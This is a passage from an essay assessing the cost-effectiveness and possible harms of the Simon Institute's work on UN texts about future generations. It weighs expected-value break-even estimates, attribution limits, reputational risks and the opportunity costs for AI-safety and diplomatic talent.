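Effective altruists would want to compare the institute with the best alternative use of the money, which is a stricter test. If a health charity can save a life for $5,000, the $3.6 million would save 720 people. The institute would need a 9% chance of achieving its one-in-a-million reduction to save as many people in expectation (720 ÷ 8,000). But if you also count the 10<sup>16</sup> future people in the lower estimate that Cremer and Kemp quote, the required chance drops to about one in 14 million. So a longtermist and a global health donor could disagree about whether to fund the Simon Institute even if they agreed on every fact about it.

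Estimating the actual chance is no easier. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the UN texts eventually reduce extinction risk by that much, and a 5% chance that the crucial part would have been missing without the institute. The product is 0.25%, just short of break-even at $1 billion. Raising either guess to 10% gives 0.5%, which makes the grants look like a good bet, but nobody has the evidence to tell 5% from 10% here.

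The calculation also can't show that the effort worked, because it contains no information about what happened. A funder could have done the same calculation in 2021, using a budget instead of the grants, and got the same answer whether states later adopted or rejected the Declaration. It can help a funder decide whether to support such work, but the attribution tests are still needed to find out whether the work made a difference.

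### Could the effort have done harm?

The break-even formula leaves out the possibility that the institute made things worse. If its work had a 0.5% chance of a $1 billion benefit and a 0.2% chance of a $1 billion harm, the expected gain would be $3 million, less than the higher estimate of the cost.

In its update, the Simon Institute thought that harm would most likely come from badly framed ideas that confused important concepts, put off allies or directed them towards work with little impact. It also worried about taking up so much space that other longtermists would stay away from international policy. This does not seem to have happened, since Oxford has started its own programme to train AI diplomats.

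The institute judged serious harm unlikely. Longtermists with experience in international policy had said its work was not particularly risky, while people who knew the UN less well were more worried. The experienced group presumably understood the UN better, but some may have been friends or partners of the institute.

A public link with effective altruism could also have damaged older campaigns for future generations, especially after FTX collapsed, though there is no clear sign that it did. The World Future Council and others had spent years building support among governments that had never heard of longtermism.

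The most likely drawback of these efforts is that they drew attention away from other work. They used little money by the standards of AI safety, but few people understand both the technical risks and diplomacy, and those who spent 2024 on the wording of UN texts could have worked on national laws or on talks between the United States and China. Diplomats' time is also scarce, and for a small mission in New York or Geneva, two days at a seminar on AI can mean two days less on a negotiation about disease outbreaks or biological weapons.
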